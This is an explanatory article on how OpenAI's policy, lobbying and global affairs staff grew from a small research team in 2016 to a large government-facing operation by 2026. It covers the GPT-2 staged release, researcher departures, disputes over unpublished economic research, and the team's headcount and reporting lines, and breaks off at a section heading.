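# The growth of OpenAI's policy, global affairs and lobbying staff

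## OpenAI and the work of a company's policy staff

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and sells access to them. Its Global Affairs team deals with governments. In its first years OpenAI had only a few policy researchers, who studied the risks of AI and advised on what OpenAI should publish. By 2026 it had an office in Washington, registered lobbyists, staff for US states and for foreign countries, and former officials and campaign strategists in senior posts.

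### From laboratory to company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and reported $1 billion in commitments from donors. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and bring products to market. In October 2025 that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board and owned 26% of the company at that point, while Microsoft owned roughly 27% and investors and current and former employees owned 47%. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of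 California and Delaware before it completed the change, so its legal form depended partly on public officials.

The company now sells to consumers, businesses and governments. Its revenue in the three months to September 2026 reached $10 billion, nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock market listing until 2027. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which Brockman, now OpenAI's president, made "time-discounted revenue" (revenue that counts for more the sooner it is earned) the company's guiding aim. This aim is very different from the one in the 2015 announcement. It does not settle what OpenAI would want from regulators, because a firm seeking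 revenue may resist a rule that delays its products but welcome one that reassures its customers or burdens smaller rivals more.

### Five kinds of work

At a company like OpenAI, "policy" covers several jobs that are easy to confuse. To see how they differ, suppose a state legislator introduces a bill that would require AI developers to tell the state within three days whenever someone uses one of their models to break into a computer network.

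Policy researchers study AI's effects and possible rules to inform decisions rather than to win a particular vote. A researcher might study a hundred past break-ins to see whether a three-day warning would have protected the next victim, and publish the answer even if it favoured a bill the company disliked. OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* describes a small group of this kind, which writes about how AI could reshape institutions over the long term and operates "like an internal think tank".

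Government relations means maintaining contacts with officials, and lobbying is the part of it that aims to influence law or policy. The everyday task is a meeting, in which the lobbyist asks the legislator's aide for fifteen days instead of three and leaves a redrafted clause. Another OpenAI job advertisement, *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs*, lists duties that include managing relationships with members of the House and Senate and preparing the company's leaders for meetings with officials. It asked for at least eight years' experience working with Republicans in the federal government, which suggests that OpenAI wanted contacts and standing as much as knowledge of AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* explains federal law's narrower definition of lobbying and the reporting duties that come with it.

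Communications staff explain the company to the press and the public. When a newspaper asks whether OpenAI opposes the bill, a press officer writes a short statement for it to print. OpenAI has a separate Communications team for this work, but its audience overlaps with that of the lobbyists. OpenAI's *Government Partnerships Communications Lead* includes policymakers among the people to "educate", along with journalists and customers.

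Product policy staff have "policy" in their titles but may never meet a government official, because they work on the company's own rules. According to OpenAI's *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager*, the team writes and enforces the rules for using ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services. Someone on the team has to decide, for example, whether ChatGPT may write working attack code for a user who claims to be testing an employer's network.

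Election spending is money used to help or hurt candidates. If the legislator in the invented case runs for Congress the next year, a political committee might buy television advertisements against the campaign. The committee would probably be a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates but may not give money to them. It must report its donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the original source of the money does not always become public. It must also keep its spending independent of any candidate or party, a condition that the Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* connects to the Supreme Court's rulings on campaign finance. Individuals, companies and labour unions may all contribute, under the rules in the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super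 PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

Election spending is also the activity hardest to place on a company's organisation chart. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC that wants federal law to override state AI laws. An executive's donation does not come from the company, and the company's lobbyists need not be involved. Legislators may not distinguish so clearly between the two when they meet the company's staff.

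The other four kinds of work also overlap in practice. Strategic Futures, the think tank, belongs to Global Affairs, the same department as the congressional lobbyists, and its program manager coordinates internal review and approval of what the group publishes. The researchers are therefore not fully separate from people trying to win votes, though this does not show that anyone bends the research to suit the lobbying. The job described in OpenAI's *US External Affairs Associate, Global Affairs* is even harder to classify. The associate listens to civil rights groups, unions and community organisations and passes their concerns back to the company, which sounds like research. The associate also looks for "trusted validators", outsiders whom a community already believes, and for third-party voices that can inform OpenAI's advocacy, which is closer to political campaigning.

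### Why a frontier developer wants such staff

The most obvious reason for an AI developer to employ policy staff is to influence rules that do not yet exist. Staff can suggest wording while a bill can still be changed, whereas once it passes the company can only comply or sue. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported three hires for state policy in September 2026, as legislators of both parties across the country were trying to regulate AI. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, described proposals that OpenAI had been preparing since August for release after the midterm elections. They included mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, which Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, calls "speed limits".

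OpenAI also sells to governments. In June 2025 OpenAI (2025) brought its sales to US public bodies into one programme, OpenAI for Government, and announced a pilot with the Defense Department under a contract worth up to $200 million. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, later announced a 27-month agreement, due to start in October 2026, that halves the usage price of ChatGPT models for federal, state, local and tribal governments, with no minimum order. Sales staff handle the orders, but the terms on which governments buy AI are a matter of policy, and an official who uses ChatGPT at work may also have a say in how the state regulates it.

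Training and running large models requires data centres, which are warehouses of specialised computers that need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. Residents in many parts of the United States have objected to them. VandeHei and Allen describe OpenAI's response as offering host communities formal commitments, proposing state legislation that would give people a say in how companies build these projects and what the community gets in return, and starting to call data centres "AI compute campuses". Each of these steps requires staff who know state legislatures or county boards, and the renaming also requires advertising expertise.

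Copyright law and export controls affect the data and chips that developers use to build models. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it copyrighted, and authors and media companies have sued OpenAI for this. Courts decide those cases under existing law, but a legislature could change the law to require payment or to permit training outright. Export controls are government limits on what companies may sell or send abroad. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips, so they affect where an American developer can build data centres overseas and how quickly foreign competitors can catch up. A developer might therefore want the government to loosen the controls for its partners and tighten them for its rivals.

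### Who can make rules for AI

In the United States, a bill becomes federal law if both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Federal agencies then set the details, within the powers Congress has given them. A bill can fail at many points in this process, and Curi writes of Congress's "inability to pass tech laws".

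States can regulate AI companies that do business with their residents unless federal law preempts them, meaning that it displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption can replace fifty sets of rules with one, or with almost none if Congress puts little in their place. Lehane has promoted another route to a single standard, which he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws and companies follow them everywhere because making separate products for different states isn't worth the trouble. Stan argues that the industry's real contest is over which government gets to decide. This argument has some merit, since a company may care more about having a single set of rules than about every detail in them. But the choice of government also affects what the rules contain, because a law that can pass in California's legislature may have no chance in Congress.

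In the European Union, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amend a proposal and must both agree to it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, a type of law that applies directly in every member state, and it covers American companies that offer their models in Europe. Because the Commission writes the first draft of a law, and later much of the guidance, a company's European staff have reason to talk to Commission officials long before any vote.

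The laws these bodies enact also vary in strength. Under a licensing law, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases certain models, so an official can stop a product in advance. A transparency law is weaker. It requires the developer to publish or report certain information, such as its safety procedures or serious accidents, but the developer does not need approval to proceed. The invented three-day bill is a transparency law, as are the California and New York laws that, by Curi's account, OpenAI has successfully influenced. A company that backs transparency laws and works against licensing can truthfully say that it supports regulation, so readers learn little from that claim alone.

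Companies value people who know these institutions from the inside, and hire many of them. Movement between government posts and the companies that government regulates or buys from is usually called the revolving door. Caulder Harvill-Childs, one of the September 2026 hires, worked for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives and managed public policy for Meta before joining OpenAI to lead its state policy in the Southeast. Such hires give a company expertise that it could hardly get otherwise. The worry is that they also give it access that others lack, and that officials may go easy on a possible future employer.

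### Did the staff change what the company says?

It remains unclear whether the growing staff changed what OpenAI says about regulation and safety, or helped its executives explain and promote what they had already decided.

OpenAI's advertisements give some weak support to the first possibility. *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* advertises a post in a unit that tracks proposed laws around the world and leads the development of the company's policy positions. At least some of the staff therefore write positions as well as deliver them, though they may not have the final say. The company has also described the purpose of the whole team in more than one way. In the congressional advertisement, the team seeks to "further regulation, industry standards, and safe and beneficial development" of AI tools. In *Agent Standards Specialist, Global Affairs*, it seeks "to shape policy so that it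 aligns with and supports our mission". The advertisements are undated and don't establish which wording came first, so the difference is not enough to show that the team's purpose changed.

Timing alone will not show whether the policy staff changed OpenAI's views either. If OpenAI hired a hundred lobbyists and then changed its view of licensing, the lobbyists might be the cause, but so might the changes over the same years in the technology, the company's finances and the party in power. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that the team's priorities, and its urgency about frontier safety, respond to "rapidly advancing capabilities". The same article presents the post-election proposals as an attempt to adapt to a Washington where Democrats were likely to gain power. Both explanations may be right even if the staff changed no one's mind.

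Stronger evidence would come from inside the company, such as drafts of a position from before and after a new head of policy arrived, or testimony from someone who lost the argument. A private request to a legislator that contradicted the company's public position would also help, as would a comparison with a rival that saw the same technical progress but hired differently. Outsiders rarely get the internal papers, so much of the case has to rest on what they can count or read.

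The number of policy staff shows how much a company is willing to invest in dealing with governments, but the total depends on who is counted. OpenAI's *Economist* advertises a job in Finance for a researcher who will write briefings for policymakers. Its *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* advertises a job in Safety Systems, on a team that works on "full stack policy problems". Excluding such jobs would understate the amount of policy research at OpenAI, but counting everyone with "policy" in their job title would include staff who enforce ChatGPT's rules.

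Disclosed spending is a useful measure because the company is legally required to report it. But a federal lobbying report leaves out most of what a company spends on research, publicity and state campaigns, and it does not list an executive's personal gift to a super PAC as company lobbying. Public statements are the most direct of the three measures because they are what the company says, but they seldom show who inside the company wanted the wording changed, or why.

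## The policy research team, 2016 to 2026

OpenAI's policy work began with Jack Clark, who covered AI for Bloomberg before joining OpenAI in 2016 as strategy and communications director and later became policy director. OpenAI then had a few dozen employees, so one person could answer reporters, advise on publication and talk to officials. Well before OpenAI had a department for dealing with lawmakers, Clark testified before House committees in April 2018 and June 2019, the second time about faked video and audio.

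Miles Brundage joined in 2018, with a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology and some experience at the US Department of Energy. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he lists three jobs over more than six years: research scientist on the Policy team, Head of Policy Research, and Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, also joined in 2018, and Gretchen Krueger joined in 2019.

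The team's exact size in these years is hard to establish. Clark, Brundage, Askell, Krueger and their colleague Irene Solaiman co-wrote a 2019 report on the language model GPT-2, which suggests the team had at least five people. Brundage later wrote that he had managed "dozens" of people at OpenAI, but that is a total over six years.

### Deciding what to publish

Brundage was still at Oxford when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018, so it was not strictly a product of OpenAI's team. Brundage and Shahar Avin of Cambridge led its 26 authors, who included Clark and Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI. They sorted the threats into digital (such as automated phishing), physical (such as weaponised drones) and political (such as surveillance and targeted propaganda). They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and make some new ones possible.

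AI researchers usually published everything, including code. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors suggested that for some kinds of work, researchers might assess the risks first and perhaps share the results only with a small group. This was the part of their advice that mattered most for OpenAI.

OpenAI adopted part of this thinking in its Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018. In the best-known clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. In another, it says it expects safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards becomes more important. The Charter lists no authors, so the policy staff's part in writing it is unclear. They could, however, cite it as a company commitment, and OpenAI quoted the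 publishing clause ten months later to justify holding back GPT-2.

### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a program that continued whatever text a user gave it, often for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version, then published larger ones over the next nine months. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values it adjusts as it learns.

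| Date in 2019 | Largest version released to the public | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published a paper and sample texts from the full model |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger versions with selected researchers |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the first six months and a model-sharing agreement for others to use |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published further test results and an updated report |

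OpenAI's stated reason was its fear that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abuse. Clark and Brundage were two of the seven people who wrote the February announcement, alongside the researchers who built the model. Their involvement is the clearest evidence that early policy staff took part in a major company decision, though it doesn't show whether the idea was theirs. In the announcement, OpenAI also called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

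Many researchers thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, since outsiders could not reproduce or examine a model they did not have. Others suspected a publicity stunt. Some objected that the secrecy would not last, and this proved correct. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy and estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. OpenAI released the original in November.

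The policy staff's best defence was that the delay gave people time to study the risks, and researchers did some of that work. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, collects their findings. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute found they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for particular ideologies. OpenAI's own detection software recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which is too low for a platform that has to sort millions of posts. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

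The Cornell scores suggest that the last stage of the delay achieved little, because a version of GPT-2 that was almost as convincing was already public. The absence of known misuse could equally mean that caution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

OpenAI again restricted access with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which it offered in June 2020 only through a paid online service. It did so partly because a service would let it cut off abusers, but also because sales would pay for research and few outsiders had the computers to run so large a model. It released no language model for download between GPT-2 and August 2025. From GPT-3 on, restricting access served both caution about release and the company's commercial interest, so it is difficult to tell how much the policy argument counted by itself.

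### Claims that outsiders can check

In April 2020 Brundage, Avin, Krueger and more than fifty others published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. It addressed a weakness in documents like the Charter, which is that anyone can promise to be careful. The paper proposed ten mechanisms to let a customer, regulator or rival test a developer's claims about safety, fairness or privacy.

Some of the report's proposals were institutional, such as third-party audits, payments to people who find bias or safety flaws, shared records of accidents, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Others were technical, such as logs that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did, and precise measurement of the computing power a project used. The report also asked governments to fund computing power for academics, who otherwise could not check the largest companies' results.

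Brundage credits the policy research teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme and driving its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests at release. He managed those teams, but the papers from those years give his account some support. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 credits Sandhini Agarwal with the analysis of bias and Krueger with editing and challenging the policy sections. OpenAI was slower to accept proposals that would have given outsiders power over it. It could choose its own red teamers and write its own system cards, but an independent auditor might publish something it would rather keep quiet.

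### Two jobs become two teams

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded a rival developer, Anthropic, with several colleagues in 2021. Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work from the start and had testified for it in Congress, was one of the co-founders, and Askell soon followed. Brundage, Krueger and Agarwal stayed at OpenAI.

Anna Makanju, who had worked in the Obama White House and at Facebook, joined in 2021 as head of public policy and took charge of relations with governments. Brundage's group did the research. One small team had done both under Clark, so OpenAI now had a government-facing function separate from its researchers for the first time. The division was probably sensible, because few people are good at both jobs and a researcher who must also keep a senator's goodwill has a reason to leave things out.

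The research continued for another three years, often with academics. In 2023 and 2024 Brundage and other staff co-wrote papers on regulating frontier models, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and on how governments could use computing hardware to control AI. The paper on frontier models discussed licensing, but it had many outside authors, and OpenAI may have let its staff publish ideas that the company did not support.

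### The end of AGI Readiness

By 2024 Brundage's team was called AGI Readiness, and Brundage was advising OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. When announcing plans to leave OpenAI that October, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that the world wasn't ready either. Brundage added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when it matters.

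In the statement, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving. Brundage wanted to publish on more subjects than OpenAI's review process allowed, and to be less biased, and seen as less biased, than an employee can be. Brundage had already told the executives and board about the gaps at OpenAI, and expected to do more for the world's readiness from outside. Fortune (2024) described the motive as a wish to work with fewer constraints, which is fair but leaves out the concern about bias. That concern is more damaging to company policy research in general, since better management would not fix it. Brundage called some publication limits reasonable in industry, mentioned helping to write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, and did not accuse the company of burying any particular finding.

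OpenAI broke up the team. Its economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, other staff joined various teams, and some projects went to Joshua Achiam's new Mission Alignment group. Obsolete's *End of an Era* presented Brundage's exit as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead. In his own, much warmer statement, Brundage recommended OpenAI as a place to work and argued that only some kinds of policy research are better done elsewhere. He later became founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*, returning to the subject of the 2020 report.

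Colleagues gave other reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in spring 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Krueger resigned that May and publicly called for better decision-making, accountability, transparency and enforcement of the company's own policies. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on frontier policy, left about a month after the team ended. In a farewell message, Campbell praised OpenAI for having supported unusual research, such as work on the possible sentience of AI systems, but no longer saw a place to do it there. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had also worked on policy papers, left in late 2024 after four years. Adler criticized the whole industry, calling the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" (Fortune, 2025).

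These first-hand statements are good evidence of what the departing staff chose to say, but weaker evidence about OpenAI as a whole, because people who were content to stay had no reason to publish one. The reasons for leaving also differ. Campbell's statement is the most direct evidence that policy research itself had lost standing at OpenAI, whereas Kokotajlo and Adler might have left even if the company had doubled the research budget.

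### The dispute over economic research

The economists had begun as part of the policy research effort. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin and two co-authors, estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. Mishkin later led AGI Readiness's economic sub-team, which moved under Chatterji in October 2024.

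Chatterji is a professor at Duke University who, by OpenAI's account, coordinated semiconductor policy in the Biden White House. The move also changed the economists' place in the company. Gizmodo, summarising a December 2025 WIRED investigation, reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Lehane was therefore responsible for both OpenAI's lobbying and its research on whether AI takes people's jobs.

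WIRED focused on Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, and that at least one other economist had left.

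The public knows of the message secondhand, from people who described it to a reporter. Cunningham's résumé confirms that he worked at OpenAI and moved in 2025 to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Neither the résumé nor METR's *Tom Cunningham* gives a reason for the move.

OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous and useful to the public. In an internal memo that WIRED obtained, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. He added that, as the leading company putting AI into the world, it also had to take responsibility for outcomes, which meant building solutions as well as publishing papers. This is a coherent view of a company's role, but it does not answer the complaint, because requiring a solution before a problem can be published would hold back the most worrying results longest.

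In September 2025, the month Cunningham left, the economists Cunningham and Chatterji and their colleagues released *How People Use ChatGPT*, a large study based on real conversations. It was substantial research and hard to dismiss as advertising, but its findings were favorable to OpenAI. So was a later finding from Chatterji's team that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Neither shows how OpenAI would have handled an unfavorable result.

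More specific allegations followed in April 2026, in a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun. As Saunders recounts in *AI Politics 13*, several people said anonymously that Lehane had stopped or sidelined work on AI's environmental impact, the gender gap and the urban-rural divide in ChatGPT use, how ChatGPT steers people's career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. They also said he had a rule against releasing anything about a problem before the company had a solution. Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

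Lehane's remark and Kwon's memo both suggest that OpenAI's leaders preferred research tied to a remedy, and because both come from named executives, that conclusion is fairly safe. The claim that Lehane personally stopped those five projects rests on anonymous sources, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how far any of the projects had got. Saunders goes further and treats the episode as the suppression of data that could have informed debates over data centres and jobs. That may be true of some of the projects, but others may have had no results to suppress. OpenAI had already published some data on the gender gap. *How People Use ChatGPT* reported that the share of users with typically feminine first names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

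Saunders's comparison with Anthropic is more telling. Anthropic faces similar commercial pressure, yet it has published findings that some users regretted decisions they had delegated to its model Claude, and that junior engineers who used Claude understood their work less well. Saunders concedes that Anthropic is also selective and benefits from a reputation for candour, but the comparison still shows that a company in this business can publish some bad news about its own product.

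### Research capacity in 2026

OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment group, which had inherited some of the AGI Readiness projects. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported early in 2026 that the company had moved the group's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist. The group had promoted OpenAI's mission to staff and the public and, according to Data Phoenix, was also responsible for checking that internal operations were consistent with it. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation.

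Achiam left in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists other exits from around the same time, including head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, and Agarwal, who had analysed bias in GPT-3 six years earlier and later led safety teams. An anonymous source told Axios that the wider executive departures were an overdue clearing-out of underperformers. Axios gives no individual reasons for Achiam or Agarwal, so their exits are weak evidence about policy research. Still, the AGI Readiness work had lost two successive teams and both of their leaders in under two years.

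Economic research survived under Chatterji. In August 2026 he was still chief economist, had a team studying AI's effects on jobs, and was looking for more staff, according to *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026), a German news article. Policy research also continued elsewhere in the company, including at the Strategic Futures think tank.

Technical staff also contributed to *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, the April 2026 paper in which OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and a 32-hour week. About three dozen researchers worked on it with the policy team, the research scientist who led the effort told The Deep View (*Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal*). That is probably more people than the whole policy team had in 2019. But they were helping to write the company's proposals, which fits Lehane's preference for solutions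 better than it answers Cunningham's complaint.

Staff had at least one outlet for personal opinions. In August 2026 OpenAI launched *Intelligence Age*, an essay series it presents as a home for independent voices. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski, who both manage teams at OpenAI, ask whether AI will give workers more or less freedom and whether it will widen or narrow differences in pay. They state that the views are theirs and not OpenAI's. This disclaimer gives them some freedom to express their own opinions, though an essay needs less cooperation from the company than a study of its private data.

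The Product Policy team has advertised a job that comes closer to what the departing economists wanted. The *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement* would be a social scientist who runs experiments and analyses real usage data to study how AI affects well-being, learning, trust and human decisions. The findings would inform product and policy decisions and, "where appropriate", contribute to outside publications. OpenAI does not say in the advertisement who would judge what is appropriate.

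## Headcount, offices and organisation of the global affairs team

OpenAI's staff who deal with governments grew in number while its policy researchers lost several teams. In June 2024, OpenAI gave the Financial Times figures for its Global Affairs team. According to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*, the team had three people at the start of 2023 and 35 at the time of the interview, and OpenAI planned to reach 50 by the end of 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure* dates the Financial Times report to 13 June.

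OpenAI's policy team in Washington had tripled to 12 people by about December 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration*, which cites Politico.

| Date | People | Who supplied the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 3 | OpenAI, to the Financial Times | Global Affairs team in all countries |
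| June 2024 | 35 | OpenAI, to the Financial Times | Global Affairs team in all countries |
| End of 2024 | 50 (a target) | OpenAI, to the Financial Times | Global Affairs team in all countries |
| Before the late 2024 expansion | About 4 | Worked out from "tripled" | Washington policy team |
| About December 2024 | 12 | Washington Examiner, citing Politico | Washington policy team |

OpenAI appears to have published no total for the whole team since June 2024, and it is not clear whether it reached 50.

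Between January 2023 and June 2024 the team grew nearly twelvefold, doubling about every five months. The percentage growth was this high mainly because the team started so small. At the same rate, it would have had about 90 people by the end of 2024. The target of 50 meant much slower percentage growth, but the team would still add slightly more people each month, a little over two instead of just under two.

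The team's share of OpenAI's workforce is unknown, because none of these figures comes with a company headcount for the same date. Other departments were growing too. The communications team grew from about eight people to more than 50 under Hannah Wong, who arrived in 2021 and ran it until January 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's communication chief steps down*. Some growth in policy staff would therefore have been normal even if OpenAI had not become more interested in influencing laws.

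It is also unclear whom the counts include. OpenAI's figure of three almost certainly leaves out the policy researchers, since Brundage's side of the work had at least that many people years earlier. The Washington figure of 12 may be broader. Alongside the new congressional and policy staff, the Washington Examiner lists Sasha Baker, who was to advise OpenAI on national security, and the chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, whose main job was research, but it is unclear whether either is among the 12.

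David Robinson, then OpenAI's head of policy planning, explained the early growth as catching up. He said three people were handling public policy when ChatGPT already had 100 million users, and sometimes nobody was free to talk when a senior official called. This explanation is plausible for 2023, but it explains less of the later hiring, because a team of 35 has enough people to take those calls.

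### From Makanju to Lehane

Anna Makanju led the team during nearly all of the growth that OpenAI has given figures for. After ChatGPT launched, she organised what Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, describes as an educational tour and charm offensive among policymakers. She sat behind Altman when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. That November OpenAI hired Chan Park from Microsoft to run policy and partnerships for the United States and Canada.

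In the same month, OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman as chief executive. Chris Lehane, a political strategist and veteran of the Clinton White House, advised him during the dispute as an outside consultant. Lehane joined the staff in the last week of April 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) reported. His first title was vice president of public works. By August he was vice president of global policy and had taken over Makanju's role.

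A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI moved Makanju against her will to a less prominent job. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. The change of leader is well established, but this account of how it happened comes from one anonymous source.

Lehane had become chief global affairs officer by July 2025. The same former employee remembered the staff before Lehane arrived as high-minded intellectuals who took OpenAI's mission seriously, and said that some colleagues were shocked when they read about his earlier campaigns. Lehane may have changed what the team did, but Makanju had built most of it. When the team had 35 people, Lehane had been at OpenAI for about seven weeks, and Computing was already reporting complaints from the industry that OpenAI was replacing AI policy specialists with ordinary technology lobbyists.

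By April 2026 Ann O'Leary, a lawyer and former chief of staff to California's governor, had also joined OpenAI, one level below Lehane, as vice president of global policy, the title he had held in 2024. That month Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. It described the company's new approach as aggressive, global and modelled on political campaigns, and linked the hiring to disputes over data centres and energy.

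OpenAI's own recruitment supports the comparison with a campaign and shows that the style was already in place before the April hires arrived. Its January job advertisement, *Head of U.S. State Policy and Partnerships* (2026), asked for someone willing to work in a "high-energy, start-up, campaign environment" and to use "all available campaign tools".

### Who answers to whom

OpenAI does not publish a full organisation chart for its policy staff, but its job advertisements, its announcements and press reports show part of the structure.

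| Part of the company | Main work | Known leader or reporting line |
|---|---|---|
| US and Canada Policy and Partnerships | Federal, state and local government | Chan Park, hired to lead it in November 2023 |
| State Policy and Partnerships | Governors, state legislators and mayors | Its head reports to the head of US and Canada |
| Policy Development and Operations | Tracking proposed laws and developing positions | Its policy managers report to its head |
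| National Security | Security officials and policymakers | Not public |
| Economic research | AI's effects on work and the economy | Ronnie Chatterji, who reported to Lehane in late 2025 |
| Strategic Futures | Frontier risks, jobs and institutions | Dean Ball, who reports to Jason Kwon |
| Communications | Press, brand and public trust | Jill Hazelbaker, who reports to Greg Brockman from December 2026 |

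The Strategic Futures think tank belongs to Global Affairs, but Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that its leader, Dean Ball, would answer to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. This arrangement gives the think tank somewhat more independence from the lobbyists than its place in the department implies, but not from the company's strategy, which is Kwon's job.

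Economic research was closer to the lobbying side. Chatterji reported to Lehane, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Lapowsky that Lehane had pushed to hire him. OpenAI offered this as a point in Lehane's favour, and it does suggest that he valued economic research, but it does not answer the departing economists' complaint.

OpenAI does not seem to have a separate policy team for infrastructure. The head of state policy supports campaigns for Stargate, the company's data centre programme. A policy manager in the Policy Development and Operations team can specialise in industrial policy, which OpenAI takes to include chip export controls, energy, building permits and government incentives, and works with the industrial compute teams. Abroad, a separate programme, OpenAI for Countries, works with governments on AI infrastructure. OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister,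 to run it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). A dispute over a data centre might therefore involve people from several parts of OpenAI, only some of whom work for Lehane.

National security work is similarly divided. Global Affairs has a National Security team, which deals with senior security officials and policymakers in several countries. OpenAI for Government is a separate team with many of the same contacts. OpenAI has advertised for an executive assistant to the leaders of both who can build "connective tissue between the two teams". The assistant would schedule their classified and unclassified meetings and run events and customer visits.

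In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, to the new post of Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. OpenAI says he will advise its leaders and outside partners, with a focus on American allies, and explain to its own teams what security institutions need. The job could involve policy work, sales or both.

### How the staff handle a bill

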